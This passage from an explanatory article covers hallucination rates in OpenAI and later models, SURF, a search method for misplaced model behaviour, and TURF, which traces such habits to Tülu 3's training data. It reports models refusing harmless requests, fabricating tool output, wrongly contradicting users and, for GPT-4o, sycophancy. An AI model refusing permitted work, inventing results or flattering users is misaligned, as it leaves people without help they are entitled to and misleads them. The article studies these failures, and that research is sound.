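| Correct | 47% | 49% | 20% |
| Hallucinated | 44% | 51% | 79% |
| Neither | 9% | 0% | 1% |
| Hallucinated, out of questions not answered correctly | 83% | 100% | 99% |

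The last two rows for each test follow from the card's figures if those figures are shares of all the questions.

OpenAI observes that o3 makes more claims overall, and so makes more accurate and more inaccurate ones. This is consistent with the PersonQA results, where o3's rate of correct answers was 12 percentage points higher than o1's and its rate of false answers was 17 points higher. OpenAI attributes o4-mini's results to its size, since smaller models know less. The results are consistent with this too, because o4-mini attempted answers about as often as o3 but was right much less often. But a small model doesn't have to hallucinate this much, since the earlier o3-mini had a rate of only 14.8% on PersonQA, as TechSpot reported.

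The fact that o3 makes more claims still needs an explanation. TechSpot also reported a hypothesis from Neil Chowdhury, a former OpenAI employee at the research nonprofit Transluce, that the kind of reinforcement learning used for these models may amplify problems that ordinary post-training reduces. The guessing incentive described earlier is one way this could happen, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* also attributes hallucination to training and evaluation that reward guessing. However, OpenAI used large-scale reinforcement learning for the whole series, including o1 and o3-mini, which had the low rates. Something about the newer training must have differed, but the card doesn't specify which rewards it used. OpenAI wrote that the cause needed more research.

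Later OpenAI models did better on other tests. OpenAI reported that, with web browsing on, GPT-5's reasoning version hallucinated at rates of 0.7% to 1.0% on three tests of long answers, compared with 4.5% to 5.7% for o3. But GPT-5's accuracy on SimpleQA fell from 46% to 44% and its hallucination rate rose from 49% to 52% after an October 2025 update to how it handles sensitive conversations, according to OpenAI. These changes are small, and the update may have changed other things as well.

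For current models, the most useful comparison is Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and business. Its hallucination rate is the share of false answers among the questions a model didn't answer correctly, as in the last row for each test in the table. The questions are different, so the rates aren't comparable with those for o3.

Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that on the original version of this test, the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points. A newer model can therefore guess much less without knowing less. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. These higher rates don't show that the newer models guess more than GPT-6 Astra,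 because the test had dropped its easiest questions in between. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have the lowest rate, 4%.

A model can have a low rate without answering many questions correctly. A model that refused every question would score 0%, and the small model LFM3-1.7B comes close to Gemini with a rate of 8%. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of false ones. It must therefore answer about 12% of all questions falsely, which is more than half of the questions it doesn't get right.

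### Searching released models for misplaced behavior

OpenAI found the goblins because employees and users noticed them. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to search for such oddities deliberately. It looks for behavior that is fine in one setting but also appears in another where it is not. For example, a model should correct users who are wrong, but Claude Haiku 4.5 replied to "Is 5+8=13?" with "No, 5+8=13 is incorrect. The correct answer is 5+8=13."

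The search tool SURF needs only to send prompts to a model and read its answers. It works from a long list of prompt attributes, such as being written in Russian or asking for a yes-or-no answer.

1. Write a rubric for one kind of failure, such as contradicting a user who is right.
2. Draw up to five attributes at random and have a language model write a prompt that has all of them. Do this about 360 times.
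3. Collect the tested model's answers and have a judge model score each one from 0 to 100 for how badly it violates the rubric.
4. Keep the highest-scoring prompts. Give each attribute a weight equal to the total score of the kept prompts that have it.
5. Repeat with the heavily weighted attributes more likely to come up, until the scores stop rising. This usually takes 5 to 15 rounds.

Murray and colleagues typically ran 15 searches in parallel for each failure, because different searches tend to settle on different attributes. The table gives the share of the 75 final outputs that violated the rubric.

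| Failure | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 | Grok 4.1 mini | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unneeded code | 28% | 15% | 32% | 0% | 12% | 4% | 47% |
| Ignoring needs such as distress | 12% | 91% | 39% | 63% | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Unneeded mathematics | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% | 8% | 24% | 13% |
| Contradicting a user who is right | 52% | 39% | 9% | 23% | 12% | 13% | 85% |
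| Refusing a harmless request | 100% | 100% | 1% | 100% | 13% | 100% | 97% |

The search keeps the worst prompts it can find, so these scores are not failure rates in ordinary use. A score of 100% for refusals means the search could easily fill its list with harmless requests that the model refuses. A behavior that scores 0% can still occur. GPT-5.1 scored 0% for unneeded code, but Murray and colleagues show it turning a list of suggestions for sunny, rainy and snowy days into Python. Opus 4.5 helped judge the answers, at least for wrongly contradicting the user, so its own low score for that behavior calls for some caution.

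The failures were repeatable. Murray and colleagues reworded each of the top 45 prompts from each search 20 times and sampled 100 answers to each version. Average failure rates were generally in the tens of percent, except for unneeded mathematics. Some failures, however, depended on tiny differences in wording. Haiku 4.5 answered no to "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" all 20 times, but never to "Is it true that 2+5=7?"

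Most of these tests ran the models without a system prompt. When Murray and colleagues added the system prompts that Anthropic publishes for Claude, failures became much rarer but didn't disappear. People who use the Claude app would therefore see fewer failures than the table indicates.

### Tracing failures to training data

Murray and colleagues studied Tülu 3, whose developers have released all its training data, to find out where such behavior comes from. The supervised part has about 940,000 examples from many datasets, each meant to teach something different. Murray and colleagues argue that a model also learns whatever else the examples in a dataset have in common.

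The tracing tool TURF starts from a bad answer and picks out the features that make it bad, such as extensive code. It finds the 1,000 closest matches among features of the training answers, then counts how often each feature appears in the corresponding training prompts. The likely trigger is the feature with the highest count among those in the prompt that produced the bad answer.

Tülu 3 responded with code to a question about language, and TURF attributed this to the prompt's formal vocabulary. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses are in a single coding dataset. In another case, only 220 training examples about who made the model led it to sometimes claim that its developer, Ai2, had also made other companies' models.

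One of these habits is that Tülu 3 uses SymPy, a Python tool, more often when a mathematics problem contains LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas. In one mathematics dataset, about 23% of the prompts contain LaTeX, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics datasets, and about 65% of the answers use SymPy. Adding LaTeX to problems without changing their meaning made Tülu 3 use SymPy 50% more often and lowered its accuracy. Tülu 3 can't run SymPy, so it sometimes makes up the output. The effect remained after RLVR on mathematics, which trains the model against an answer checker, even though made-up results are often wrong and wrong answers earn no reward.

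Shared features show only a correlation, so Murray and colleagues also retrained models on altered data. Tülu 3 had learned to deny true facts about inventions, such as that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. About 250 training examples use the same question format to correct false claims, such as that James Watt invented the airplane. Removing these examples, or adding ones that confirm true claims, made the retrained models deny true facts less often. Every version still rejected more than 90% of false claims.

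A second experiment studied a harmless habit of Tülu 3, which often ends its answers to two-part mathematics problems with "I hope it is correct". The phrase appears in over 100,000 training examples. Models trained on the same data without the phrase never used it.

These experiments have the controls that OpenAI's accounts lack, but they test supervised data, not rewards, because Murray and colleagues didn't repeat the reinforcement learning stage. They also compared Tülu 3's released checkpoints and found that DPO and RLVR strengthened some habits and weakened others in ways they couldn't predict. An odd behavior in a model trained by reinforcement learning may therefore have started in its supervised data. This is another reason to be careful about attributing the goblins to rewards, since GPT-5.5's supervised data also contained creature words.

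### Missing controls and selective publication

Only OpenAI could run the matched controls missing from its cases, because outsiders can't retrain a closed model. For GPT-4o, the control would leave out user ratings but keep the memory changes and fresher data. At best, outsiders can usually compare released checkpoints, as with OLMo 3.

Developers also choose which cases to investigate and publish. The goblin references were funny, mostly harmless and easy to count with a word search. OpenAI explained the sycophancy in GPT-4o only after the updated model had reached the public. A gradual loss of detail in answers would be harder to notice and less appealing to write about, and a company has little reason to investigate an unchecked property that improved. The published cases therefore can't show how often training on one property changes another, or how often the change is for the worse.

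Tools like SURF partly solve this problem, because outside researchers can use them on any model that answers prompts. But researchers still have to think of a failure to search for, and the search won't find improvements. Tracing a failure to its source requires the training data, which Murray and colleagues had for only one of their seven models.
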